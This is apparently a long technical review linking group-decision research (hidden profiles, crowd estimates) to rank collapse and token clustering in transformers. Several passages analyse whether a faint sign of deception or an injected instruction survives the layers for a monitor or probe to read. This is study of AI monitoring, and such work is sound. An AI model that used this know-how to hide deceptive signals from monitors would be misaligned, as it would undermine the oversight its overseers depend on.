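*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) examines something similar in group discussions. Students met in groups of four to choose among three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight positive attributes against four for each of the others. In one condition, every student read all the information. In two others, each student read only two of A's eight positive attributes, a different two for each student, and all four of A's negative ones. Each group still had the complete information between them, an arrangement psychologists call a hidden profile.

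When every member had read all the information, 83% of 18 groups chose candidate A, compared with 18% of 38 groups when A's good points were divided among the members. Discussion made matters slightly worse. In the condition where the descriptions favored candidate B, support for A fell from 25% before the discussion to 20% after it, while support for B rose from 61% to 75%. The seven groups that chose A despite having divided information each had at least two members who preferred A from the start.

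Stasser and Titus explain this partly by the fact that the more members know something, the more likely one of them is to remember and mention it. If each of four members independently mentions any fact they know with probability 0.3, a fact that all four know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, and a fact that only one knows comes up with probability 0.3. People also tend to bring up facts that support the candidate they already prefer.

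Later experiments agree with much of this. A meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues, cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* added financial rewards and gave all members the same preferences, and groups still usually chose the worse option. The main cause was faulty memory. When someone misremembered a fact that everyone had read, others usually corrected it, but nobody could correct a mistake about a fact that only one person had. *Information pooling* (1998) had three-person groups guess which of two professors was nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended on how much unshared information they discussed, but not on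 how much shared information they discussed.

Groups of language models have a similar weakness. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built a test in which several copies of a model each receive shared facts and a private clue, and must decide together. A task counts as a hidden profile if a single agent with all the facts solves it at least 80% of the time and agents with partial facts solve it at most 20% of the time before discussion. According to *Consilience* (2026), such groups fail in many of the same ways as human groups, and adding agents or rounds doesn't reliably help.

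In these experiments, though, much of the private information was lost because members never mentioned it in the discussion or misstated it. That is more like a token that gets almost no attention than one whose signal fades in an equal average.

### Social influence can help or hurt

Experiments with numerical estimates are closer to DeGroot's model. Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students, in groups of 12, answer six questions five times each. Depending on the question, students saw nothing between rounds, the average of the group's latest answers, or everyone's answers. Seeing other answers made the estimates much more alike, but it didn't significantly reduce the error of the group's combined estimate. The squared error of the combined estimate equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their answers, so the individuals must have become more accurate on average.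 They also became more confident, although the combined estimate had hardly improved.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found benefits with a different design. They randomly assigned people to networks of 40 or to a control group without social information. Everyone gave an independent estimate and then revised it. When all members had equally many contacts, the group's mean became more accurate. In networks with one highly connected person, the result depended on how accurate that person was, as the theorem on influence weights suggests. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) also reports that people with better estimates tended to change them less, which gave them more influence than the network alone would have.

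A group can give its informed members extra weight without anyone identifying them, as long as informed people are harder to persuade, but this doesn't always work. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four datasets with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of social influence depends on the combination of how centralized the network is and how the initial estimates are distributed.

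More communication can also reduce what a group learns. In *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2017) put 40 people in a sequence, where each had a private clue and saw some of the earlier guesses. Information flowed one way, as it does under a causal mask. People had a 25% chance of seeing each earlier guess in 130 sparse networks and a 75% chance in 130 dense ones. Compared with people who saw no guesses, the last eight people were correct 12.6% more often in the sparse networks and only 5.7% more often in the dense ones. In the dense networks, the guesses people saw repeated the same early clues more often, and people mistook this repetition for new evidence.

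### Recovering what a minority knows

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Dražen Prelec, H. Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to find the correct answer when only a minority gives it. They ask people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that more people give than the group predicted.

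The standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't, but many people think so. Suppose 60% say yes and predict on average that 85% of people will agree. The other 40% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they expect the mistake to be common and predict 70% yes. The average prediction is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 70% = 79% yes, or 21% no. In fact 40% say no, which is more than predicted, so the rule correctly selects no. In tests that included state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote.

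The method works only if a sizable minority knows the answer. If one person in 10,000 knows it, the answer gets 0.01% of the votes, and it is surprisingly popular only if the average prediction is below that. If just 1% of respondents predict a share of 5%, the average is already at least 0.05%. Tokens also make no predictions about each other. For a monitor, the nearest equivalent is perhaps to compare a token's score with the usual score for that kind of text.

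### Tokens are not noisy estimates of one number

Several assumptions behind these results don't hold inside a transformer. The most basic is that all members of the crowd estimate the same quantity. Tokens in a document carry different information, so their vectors don't scatter around a single true value, and a difference between two tokens is often content the model needs.

A token's vector also has thousands of dimensions, and the noise may be much smaller in some directions than in others. The calculation for the mean used noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the other tokens' components in the signal's direction are close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the same lone signal of 6 moves the mean by 6 standard errors instead of 0.06. A probe or a later attention head sensitive to this direction could read the signal even after an equal average over 10,000 tokens.

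Dependence between tokens makes a lone signal harder to detect in the mean. Neighboring words share a topic, and after the first layer their vectors also contain averages of the same earlier tokens. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.01, the standard error of the mean for 10,000 scores is about 0.1 instead of 0.01. The lone signal of 6 then moves the mean by 0.006 standard errors, and adding more tokens barely reduces the noise.

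Finally, Golub and Jackson assume fixed weights, whereas attention's weights depend on the input. A head that gives all tokens the same score takes a mean. If one token scores so far above the rest that it gets nearly all the weight, the head copies that token's value almost unchanged, which is close to taking a maximum. Like a maximum, the head will also copy a harmless token that happens to score that high.

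## Rank collapse in stacked attention, and what the rest of the transformer does about it

With fixed weights, averaging shrinks the differences within a group by about the same factor in every round. Attention can shrink them much faster, because its weights depend on the tokens. As tokens become more alike, their attention weights do too, and tokens with the same weights receive the same average. Dong and colleagues proved that this feedback can make rank collapse accelerate from layer to layer in a network of nothing but attention layers. (The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its rows span, and a matrix whose rows are all equal has rank 1.)

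### Why the rate is cubic

Let x be the common vector that lies closest to all the tokens, and write token i's vector as x + rᵢ. The token spread s is the overall size of the deviations rᵢ. Every query and every key then also has a common part and a part that comes from the token's own deviation. If token i's query is q + aᵢ and token j's key is k + bⱼ, the score is

$$(q+a_i)\cdot(k+b_j)=q\cdot k+a_i\cdot k+q\cdot b_j+a_i\cdot b_j.$$

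The terms q·k and aᵢ·k are the same for every j, so they cancel in the softmax. The term q·bⱼ is the same for every i, so it shifts every token's attention toward the same tokens. Only aᵢ·bⱼ makes one token's attention weights differ from another's. Both of its factors are proportional to s, so the differences are of order s².

Each token now receives x plus a weighted average of the deviations. Two of these averages differ only because their weights differ, so the new differences are of order s² × s = s³. Dong and colleagues turn this into a bound: after one layer with a single head, the spread is at most cs³. The constant c is 4β/√d, where d is the length of the query vectors and β limits the combined size of the query, key and value matrices. Over L layers, this gives

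$$s_L\le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\,s_0^{\,3^L}.$$

With c = 1 and a starting spread of 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. If each layer instead halved the spread, the spread would still be about 0.06 after three layers.

Using several heads per layer multiplies c by the number of heads but doesn't change the exponent. Each path in the sum from the first section is a single-head network that collapses in this way. Each added layer multiplies the number of paths by the number of heads, but it also triples the exponent, which soon has a much larger effect.

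The bound guarantees a collapse only if cs² is below 1 at the start. With c = 1 and a starting spread of 2, it allows a spread of 8 after one layer and 512 after two. So the weights and the starting spread must both be small, or one must be small enough to offset the other. The proof also replaces eˣ with 1 + 2x, which is an upper bound only for x up to about 1.26, so the deviations can't change a token's scores by much more than 1.

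Long texts make these conditions hard to meet. Dong and colleagues measure s as the geometric mean of two totals: the largest sum of deviations in any one coordinate across all tokens, and the largest sum in any one token across all coordinates. If each of 1,000 coordinates deviates by 0.01 in each of 10,000 tokens, the totals are 100 and 10, so s is about 32 and c would have to be below 0.001. In experiments, however, they saw collapse well outside the range the theorem covers.

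The cubic rate also requires every token to attend to every other, as in the older model BERT. Under a causal mask, even identical tokens have different attention weights, because the second token attends to two tokens and the thousandth to a thousand. If all scores are equal, the second token gives itself a weight of 0.5, so its difference from the first token halves in each layer, which is ordinary exponential decay. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) proves that masked attention alone collapses exponentially, provided the query, key and value matrices don't make the vectors or scores grow without limit.

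The guaranteed rate is slow, though. With a full causal mask, the spread after n layers is at most a constant times (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the smallest unmasked attention weight. In a text of 10,000 tokens, ε can't exceed 0.0001, so after 60 layers the factor (1 − ε)ⁿ is still at least 0.9999⁶⁰, or about 0.994. The theorem therefore establishes what happens in an infinitely deep stack, but guarantees almost no reduction in the spread over 60 layers.

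Experiments show a faster collapse. Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, three early language models, and ran them on 128-token excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. The spread fell rapidly towards zero in all three. Wu and colleagues found the same with causal masks, but the collapse was slower when each token could attend only to its immediate neighbors.

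### What a skip connection preserves

Skip connections add paths that bypass some of the layers. In a network with 12 layers of 12 heads, only 144 of the 23 trillion paths go through exactly one head, but short paths may do much of the work. Dong and colleagues trained small networks to memorize labels, sort letters and find the outermost points in a set, and then tested paths of each length separately. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. On a one-head path, a rare token's information needs only one round of averaging to reach the last token. (The attention weights on that path still depend on what earlier layers have computed.)

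For the network as a whole, they proved only that infinitely many weight settings keep the spread at or above its starting value. Their example sets all value matrices to zero, so attention adds nothing and every token keeps its starting vector. Some weights therefore avoid collapse, but the proof doesn't establish whether training finds them.

To see what can happen when attention does add something, suppose every token receives h times the mean of all tokens, and the value matrices leave vectors unchanged:

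$$x_i \;\to\; x_i+h\,\bar{x}.$$

The difference between two tokens stays the same, because both receive the same addition. The mean grows by a factor of 1 + h per layer. For h = 0.1, it grows by a factor of 1.1⁶⁰, or about 304, over 60 layers. Once normalization brings the vectors back to a standard length, the differences are about 300 times smaller relative to the mean.

A rare token still stands out from the others, because all deviations from the mean have shrunk by the same factor. If it started five times as far from the mean as a typical token, it still is. A probe can subtract the common part and enlarge what remains, though rounding is one limit on this. In bfloat16, a number format that many language models use, rounding errors can reach 0.4% of a number, while a difference that began as large as the common part is now only 0.3% of it. In later attention heads, a deviation that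 would have raised a token's score by 6 now raises it by 0.02, unless the head's query and key matrices compensate.

The result changes if the value matrix writes into another direction. Suppose it reads each vector's first coordinate and writes into the second, and that the first coordinates average 1 while the second ones start at 0. Each layer then adds 0.1 to every token's second coordinate. After 60 layers the mean has gone from (1, 0) to (1, 6). It is about six times as long, so the relative differences have fallen sixfold rather than 300-fold. If the value matrix instead reverses the sign of what it reads, the mean shrinks to 0.9⁶⁰ of its size, or about 0.2%, and the relative differences grow.

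*Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner, 2024) shows that when a network repeats one layer with fixed attention weights, each layer multiplies each pattern of token vectors by 1 + λμ, where λ is an eigenvalue of the combined value and output matrix and μ is an eigenvalue of the attention matrix. The pattern in which all tokens are equal has μ = 1, and every other pattern has a smaller μ. If all the λ are positive, the equal pattern grows fastest and the tokens converge. If they all lie between −1 and 0, a pattern in which tokens differ comes to dominate. With λ = −0.5, for example, each layer halves the equal pattern but shrinks a pattern with μ = 0.2 by only 10%.

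In that second case the tokens remain different but usually end up as multiples of a single vector, so the token matrix still has rank 1. Dovonon and colleagues assume that every attention weight is positive, which rules out causal masking, and they leave out normalization and feed-forward layers because these make the eigenvalues intractable.

The skip connection's strength also matters. If the skip path multiplies each vector by α, the relative differences in the simple example are multiplied by α/(α + h) at each layer. For h = 0.1, this factor is 0.91 at the normal strength of α = 1 and 0.17 at α = 0.02. *Controllable AI* (2026) reports an experiment that varied α in pretrained ALBERT and Mamba models (Mamba isn't a transformer). In both, the spread at the last layer collapsed only when α was in a narrow band around zero.

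Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, goes further and states a theorem that attention with a skip connection raises the rank for almost every input whose rank is below the maximum. But inputs below the maximum rank make up a set of measure zero, so a statement about almost every input doesn't constrain them. If the value matrices are zero, for instance, the rank stays the same. Rank is also a weak safeguard for a faint signal, since it counts a direction fully however little the tokens vary along it. In the simple example, the relative differences fall 300-fold while the rank doesn't change.

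### Feed-forward layers

A feed-forward layer can widen small differences between tokens. Suppose two tokens have values of 0.95 and 0.85 in some direction, and one unit of the layer outputs ten times the amount by which the value exceeds 0.9, and 0 otherwise. Its outputs are 0.5 and 0, so the difference grows from 0.1 to 0.5. The layer can't separate identical tokens, however, because it processes each token separately with the same weights.

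In Dong and colleagues' bound, a feed-forward layer multiplies c by the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can enlarge a difference. This loosens the bound, but the exponent remains 3ᴸ. A layer that strongly enlarges useful differences may also enlarge noise.

*TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower bound on the error of such a layer. If two tokens' vectors are δ apart, the layer enlarges differences at most L-fold, and the task requires outputs C apart, then the output for at least one of the tokens must be off by at least (C − Lδ)/2. With δ = 0.01, L = 5 and C = 1, that is 0.475, close to the error of 0.5 from giving both tokens the same output halfway between the two targets. The layer would need a much larger L to produce the right output for a rare token whose vector has come that close to its neighbors'.

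*Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) shows that, at initialization, causal attention makes tokens more similar in every layer, and feed-forward layers reduce this similarity only mildly.

### The dispute over layer normalization

Layer normalization rescales each token's vector to a standard size, usually after subtracting the mean of its coordinates. Dong and colleagues concluded that it "plays no role" in preventing collapse. They wrote the rescaling as a matrix that multiplies the token matrix from the right, absorbed it into W, and noted that multiplication from the right can't raise the rank.

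Wu and colleagues found an error in this argument. Normalization divides each token by its own size, which rescales the rows of the token matrix, so the scaling matrix belongs on the left, where W can't absorb it. But they prove that normalized tokens still converge to one point if the value matrices only rotate or reflect vectors and there are no skip connections or feed-forward layers. For a causal mask, their proof also requires that no two tokens start more than 90 degrees apart.

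With other value matrices, normalization can keep tokens apart forever. Wu and colleagues give an example with two tokens and a causal mask, in which the second token always averages itself equally with the first. The value matrix adds w times a vector's first coordinate to its second. If w = 2 and the first token is at (0, 1), it stays there. If the second is at (−0.5, −0.87), the average of the two is (−0.25, 0.07). The value matrix adds 2 × (−0.25) to the second coordinate, which gives (−0.25, −0.43). This vector has the same direction as the second token's original vector but half the length, so normalization returns the token to where it started. Without normalization, the second token's first coordinate would halve in every layer, so the value matrix would push it away from the first token less and less, and the two would converge.

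They also show that for longer texts and suitable weights, a causal network has equilibria of every rank from one to the maximum, and a non-negligible share of inputs never converges to a single direction. They chose the weights for this purpose, and in their simulations only a small range of starting vectors led to these equilibria. So normalization can allow a network to avoid collapse without a skip connection, but probably doesn't do so reliably by itself.

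Cirrincione describes layer normalization as exactly rank-neutral, meaning that the tokens span as many dimensions after normalization as before. His theorem covers a single normalization step and assumes, among other things, that no token's coordinates are all equal and that the tokens' sizes have no exact linear relation to their coordinates. This doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues, who study the effect of many layers of attention and normalization.

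Normalization can erase a signal that consists only of a vector's length. If one token has the vector x and another has 2x, normalization makes them identical, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that many implementations add to avoid division by zero. No later step can then separate them unless a skip connection carries the original vectors past the normalization. Most recent models have such a connection because they normalize only the input to attention and to the feed-forward layer, an arrangement called pre-norm. The original transformer used post-norm, which normalizes the sum after each skip connection.

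### Token spread in trained models

The most common measure of token similarity is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Another measure, effective rank, counts the directions in which tokens vary, giving less weight to directions with little variation. *KiteNorm* (2026) reports that its preferred measure, which is similar to average cosine similarity, behaves like other measures of rank collapse in practice, but in other experiments the measures clearly disagree.

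Dovonon and colleagues compared measures on seven pretrained models, six for images and one for language. Tokens became more alike with depth in most of the image models, but less alike in one small one. The language model was a version of BERT trained in one day on one graphics card, and its token similarity rose and fell repeatedly. They also recorded how each type of layer changed the effective rank and the spread relative to the mean token.

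| Layer type | Models in which it raised the relative spread | Models in which it raised the effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Feed-forward | 6 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Normalization | 3 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

Attention mostly had the effect that the averaging picture predicts. Feed-forward layers usually moved tokens further from their mean, but along fewer directions. Normalization raised the effective rank in all seven models. This is compatible with Cirrincione's theorem because effective rank, unlike exact rank, depends on how much the tokens vary in each direction.

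Wu and colleagues measured the token vectors of BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens each. The vectors kept full rank through all layers, while their average cosine similarity increased. This would happen if the vectors shared a large common part but kept their small differences, as in the simple example with h = 0.1.

Other language models came closer to collapse. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, trained a 24-layer GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles. In layers 12 and 24, the most frequent cosine similarity between two tokens was 1. Letting each layer reuse attention scores from earlier layers reduced the similarity and improved the model's text predictions. *ShiftRAG* (2026) examined four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Llama families. Tokens generally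 became more aligned with one another as depth increased, most clearly in the late layers, and effective rank fell or stayed low. The trend was stronger in models further trained to produce search representations as well as text.

Li and Altafini (2026), in *Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method*, studied which direction tokens align with. If we ignore the feed-forward part, a layer tends to turn tokens towards the main eigenvector of its combined output and value matrix, the direction that this matrix amplifies most. In ALBERT, which repeats the same layer, all tokens converge to that direction when the feed-forward part is removed. In GPT-2 and BERT, the alignment remains weak because each layer has a different main direction and amplifies it barely more than its second-strongest direction. Alignment would help a minority signal that lies along the main direction and hurt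 one that lies along another.

Smoothing can even improve a model. Zhang and Papyan replaced some or all ordinary heads with Laplacian heads, which pass on the difference between a token and its attention average rather than the average. If a token has the value 1, its average is 0.2, and the value matrix multiplies the difference by −0.5, the head adds −0.4 and the token moves to 0.6, halfway to the average. Language models with 135 million to 1.45 billion parameters predicted text slightly better with these heads. In the largest models, the tokens varied along fewer directions, and tokens followed by the same next word formed tighter groups.

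That helps predict the next word, but it may be bad for a monitor. A hint of deception that doesn't affect the next word is part of the variation within such a group, which these heads reduce. Zhang and Papyan didn't test whether such signals remain readable.

### Collapse during training

Some collapses happen during training. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) followed three Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that their effective rank dropped within the first 128 training steps and later partly recovered. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* finds that a post-norm network instead starts training close to collapse and has trouble leaving it, because the gradient that could make tokens less similar fades as it travels back to earlier layers.

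In *Force without transmission*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) deliberately caused a collapse to see whether models would recover from it. They trained small pre-norm language models with 12 or 24 layers, then gradually reduced the strength of the skip connections from 1 to 0.02. The models' prediction error rose almost to that of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone. None of 18 collapsed models recovered by itself in 4,000 further training steps. Adding penalties for similar token vectors to the training objective didn't help either.

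The reason is that when all tokens are alike, changing where a token attends has no effect, so the training signal for the query and key matrices almost vanishes. It was below 10⁻⁶ in nearly all the collapsed models, compared with about 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy ones. When Hofmann and Mäder gradually restored the skip connections to full strength, all 18 models regained their rank. But the models had collapsed at a strength of 0.02 to 0.03, and they recovered only at 0.25 or more, in most cases close to 1. At the end of the experiment, their prediction error was still higher than that of healthy models.

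Whether a model recovers from rank collapse depends partly on the cause. After a short burst at 16 times the normal learning rate, all eight models regained their rank without help, because their intact skip connections still let the training signal through. After a burst at 32 times the normal rate, none of eight recovered within the same number of steps, although their rank was rising. These models had only about 10 million parameters, far fewer than current language models. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) derives how to choose the skip strength and the size of the initial weights to avoid both rank collapse and the opposite problem, in which attention concentrates on very few tokens.

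### What averages hide about a single token

Nearly all of these measurements combine every token in a text, so they can miss what happens to a rare one. Suppose 127 of 128 tokens have the same vector and the last one is perpendicular to it. Only one pair in 64 includes the unusual token, so the average cosine similarity is 0.984, which looks like collapse even though the rare signal is still distinct. Hofmann and Mäder's measure, which subtracts the mean token and then counts directions, would equal 1, its value at full collapse, because the remaining differences all lie along one line. Conversely, ordinary tokens may stay far apart while a faint cue in one of them disappears.

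Jaiswal and colleagues come closer to measuring a single token. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one token, such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen" or 1847 and 1849, and compared the vectors of those two tokens in each layer of a 1-billion-parameter model. The distance between the two vectors stayed near zero through most layers and grew only in the last few. For numbers, the distance was still small in the last layer.

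They also found that words which are rare in the training data have poorly trained starting vectors. They estimate that in 200 billion tokens of training data, the rarest tokens appear only about 1,660 times each, and the most common ones more than a billion times. A minority signal is rare in a different sense, since an injected instruction can consist entirely of common words.

Jaiswal and colleagues argue that once the middle layers erase the distinction between two tokens, it is lost for good, but for most of their pairs the distance grows again near the last layer. Everything before the swapped token is identical in both sentences, and under a causal mask the token can't attend to what follows, so the later difference must have come from a small one that survived the middle layers. They also report distances without scaling them by the length of the vectors or the usual spread between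 tokens, so a small distance could partly reflect short vectors. And because they compared the vectors at the swapped token, their result is about whether a signal persists there, not whether it reaches the last token.

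## One cluster or several: how long small groups of tokens last

Before tokens reach consensus, they often form a few separate clusters of nearly equal vectors. If the tokens of an injected instruction form their own cluster, their signal stays distinct until that cluster merges with a larger one. A model with dozens of layers may reach its last layer before this happens.

### Tokens on a sphere

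Most of the theory uses a simplified transformer in which normalization gives every token's vector a length of 1. The vectors are then points on a sphere and differ only in direction. Each layer moves token i by the rule

$$x_i \;\to\; \frac{x_i+\eta V\sum_j a_{ij}x_j}{\left\|x_i+\eta V\sum_j a_{ij}x_j\right\|}.$$

The sum is the attention average, with attention weights a_ij, and V is the value matrix. The number η sets how much attention adds to the vector from the skip connection, and the division restores the length to 1. Layers act as time steps, so studying a very deep network means studying where the points end up. Altafini analyzes this rule directly. Most other papers let η shrink towards zero and treat time as continuous, so they can use differential equations.

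In the simplest version, V leaves vectors unchanged, and the score between two tokens is β times the cosine of the angle between them. The factor β sets the sharpness of the softmax. At β = 0 all tokens get equal weight, and at large β a token attends almost only to tokens that point in nearly the same direction.

The model usually has one head, no feed-forward layers and the same weights in every layer. It also normalizes the token's vector itself, as a post-norm transformer does. In a pre-norm transformer, a token's vector can grow longer with depth, and then an addition of a given size changes its direction less in later layers.

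### When all tokens end at one point

*A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) describes conditions under which the simplest version provably ends in a single cluster. One is that all tokens start in one hemisphere, meaning that some direction is less than 90 degrees from every token. Almost every starting arrangement meets this condition if there are no more tokens than dimensions. Real texts can have more tokens than dimensions, but trained models often give their tokens a large common part, which also puts them in one hemisphere. However, the guaranteed rate of convergence is of order e^(−β), which is about 0.00005 at β = 10.

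Without normalization, tokens gather around limiting shapes that depend on where they started, as Geshkovski and colleagues showed in their original 2023 paper. *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions on the weights under which the distances between tokens grow or shrink. For instance, distances never shrink if V leaves vectors unchanged and scores are inner products. Tokens can still become more alike in direction, because their lengths grow too. Pham and colleagues also trained a 24-layer model whose weights they constrained to fit their theory. Its tokens formed groups with similar directions in the later layers, even with normalization and feed-forward layers.

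Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and Tabuada (2025) prove in *Consensus Is All You Get* that tokens converge to a single point under several sets of assumptions. Their result for causal attention allows any query and key matrices and lets the weights change with depth, but it requires a symmetric value matrix and tokens that all start in one hemisphere. They illustrate the theory with experiments on GPT-2. In their 2026 review, Rodríguez Abella and colleagues conclude that large language models exhibit consensus. However, the proofs describe what happens as the number of layers grows without limit, so they don't establish how close tokens get within a model's actual depth.

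Under a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so it never moves if the value matrix V leaves vectors unchanged. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) proves that all other tokens then converge to it from almost every starting arrangement, for any query and key matrices. With other value matrices, even the first token turns towards an eigenvector of V and so loses most of its content.

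Altafini works out which eigenvector the tokens align with when V is symmetric. If every token attends equally to all others, almost every starting position leads to consensus along the eigenvector with the most positive eigenvalue, which need not be the eigenvalue of largest magnitude. Suppose V has eigenvalues 1 and −1.5 and η = 0.1. At consensus, the rule multiplies the first direction by 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 and the second by 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, so the tokens align with the first. With real attention weights, Altafini proves only that this consensus is locally stable, meaning that tokens return to it after a small disturbance.

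He then tested the prediction on the weights of ALBERT-large, without its feed-forward layers. In 1,000 trials with 10 tokens each, the tokens quickly moved close together. They turned more slowly towards the predicted eigenvector or its opposite, and had not finished turning by the model's 24th and last layer. Ten tokens are very few, though, and a rare signal in a real text would compete with many more.

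### Two opposite clusters

Tokens can also come to rest in two groups pointing in exactly opposite directions. This arrangement is always unstable under equal attention but can be stable with content-dependent weights. One requirement for stability in Altafini's theorem amounts to each group giving more than half of its attention to itself.

If 9,980 tokens point in one direction and 20 in the opposite one, the score is β within a group and −β between groups. A token in the small group then gives its own group a total weight proportional to 20e^β and the large group a total weight proportional to 9,980e^(−β). The first is larger if β is above 3.1, but that isn't enough to make the groups stable. In Altafini's simulations, stable opposite groups were rare, and a slightly larger disturbance moved the tokens on one side to the other. For several heads, he found no evidence, by proof or simulation,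 that such groups can be stable.

Causal attention may be more favorable to small groups of tokens. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* conjectured that if all eigenvalues of V are positive and different, almost every starting arrangement of tokens leads to two clusters, at the main eigenvector and its opposite. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) partially resolves this conjecture. It assumes that V is symmetric with eigenvectors that don't change from layer to layer, that the query and key matrices keep the main direction separate from all others, and that the weights converge with depth.

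Their main theorem assumes that every token but the last has converged to one of the two points. Except on a single path, the last token then repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to one of them. This is weaker than convergence, because the token could move away in between. As stated, the theorem also can't be applied to the second token, then the third, and so on, because it assumes that all earlier tokens have fully converged. Nguyen and colleagues also show that the conjectured behavior can fail when the largest eigenvalue is negative, and write that their assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly in trained transformers.

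Their simulations did produce two clusters. One set used 200 layers that satisfied the assumptions, in up to 128 dimensions. Another passed 64 two-dimensional tokens through 5,000 identical blocks with four heads and random weights. Both used many more layers than ordinary language models do.

Two clusters preserve slightly more information than one, since each token's final position shows only which cluster it joined. A hint of deception would survive only if it moved its token into a different cluster from the one the token would otherwise have joined.

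### Why clusters merge slowly

A metastable state lasts for a very long time but not forever. Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, prove that tokens on the sphere can stay near an arrangement of several clusters for an exponentially long time before they all merge into one. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) explains that the forces between clusters are then roughly e^(−cβ), for some constant c. It tracks the process with an energy that rises as tokens become more alike. The energy stays almost constant while the clusters are apart and jumps when two of them merge, so its graph looks like a staircase.

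The same thing happens with a causal mask. In a simulation in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, 200 tokens formed seven clusters by time 150, which had barely moved by time 500. If η = 0.1, one unit of time is about ten layers, so even forming the seven clusters would take about 1,500 layers. In a real model, many tokens might not have joined any cluster by the last layer.

The paper also finds that tokens starting far from every earlier token serve as centers for some of the clusters, but not all. These tokens stay nearly still for a long time because they have almost nothing similar to attend to except themselves. An injected instruction that resembles nothing before it could therefore start its own cluster.

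### A small group of 20 tokens

A small example makes the time scale concrete. Let 20 tokens of an injected instruction share one direction and the other 9,980 tokens of a document share another, at an angle θ. Let V leave vectors unchanged, let every token attend to every other, and set η = 0.1. Members of the small group have a score of β for each other and β cos θ for the rest of the document, so the score gap is β(1 − cos θ). The share of attention that they give to the large group is

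$$p=\frac{9{,}980}{9{,}980+20\,e^{\beta(1-\cos\theta)}}.$$

At 90 degrees, the large group gets 77% of the small group's attention when β = 5 and 2.2% when β = 10. The two groups get equal attention when the gap is 6.2, because e^6.2 is about 499, the ratio of their sizes.

The small group now turns towards the large one at a speed proportional to p, while the large group hardly moves. The table gives the approximate number of layers until the cosine similarity between the groups reaches 0.99.

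| Sharpness β | Groups start 60° apart | 90° apart | 120° apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 28 | 33 |
| 5 | 22 | 29 | 43 |
| 10 | 23 | 80 | 8,800 |
| 15 | 27 | 4,900 | 11 million |

With β = 10, groups that start 90 degrees apart are still about 85 degrees apart after 30 layers. As they get closer, the score gap shrinks and the pull becomes stronger. The angle reaches 60 degrees after about 57 layers, and the groups merge only 23 layers later. The small group would therefore be almost unchanged at the end of a 30-layer network but absorbed by the end of an 80-layer one.

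The size of the small group also affects how long it lasts. If only one token carries the signal, it has no others in its group to attend to, so it places 31% of its attention on the large group at the start and merges with it after about 31 layers instead of 80.

Groups that start exactly opposite each other never merge under this rule, because the pull between them has no sideways part. *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention* (2026) calculates how long two equal, nearly opposite clusters take to merge in a related model where attention is repulsive. This time is the product of one factor that is exponentially large, because attention between the clusters is weak, and another that grows only logarithmically as their starting positions get closer to exactly opposite.

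A sharp softmax protects the small group but also isolates it. Suppose the document's last token belongs to the large group. With the two groups 90 degrees apart and β = 10, that token gives the 20 instruction tokens less than a ten-millionth of its attention in total, so almost none of the signal preserved in the small group reaches it.

Trained models can avoid this trade-off with a head that attends to commands, which lets the last token read the small group while that group keeps its own direction. But learned scores can also make the small group attend mostly to the large one from the start, in which case the table greatly overestimates how long the small group lasts.

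### Groups that never merge

In bounded-confidence models, minority groups can last forever. In the best-known version, which Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause published in 2002, each person averages their own opinion with all others within a distance ε of it.

If nine people start at 0, one starts at 1 and ε = 0.3, nobody ever changes their opinion. With softmax attention, the tenth person would give the others at least a tiny weight, and the effect would add up over time. People in between can still link groups that are too far apart to listen to each other. If three people start at 0, 0.25 and 0.5, the outer two ignore each other, but both listen to the middle one. After one round they are at 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375, close enough that everyone listens to everyone, and in the next round they agree.

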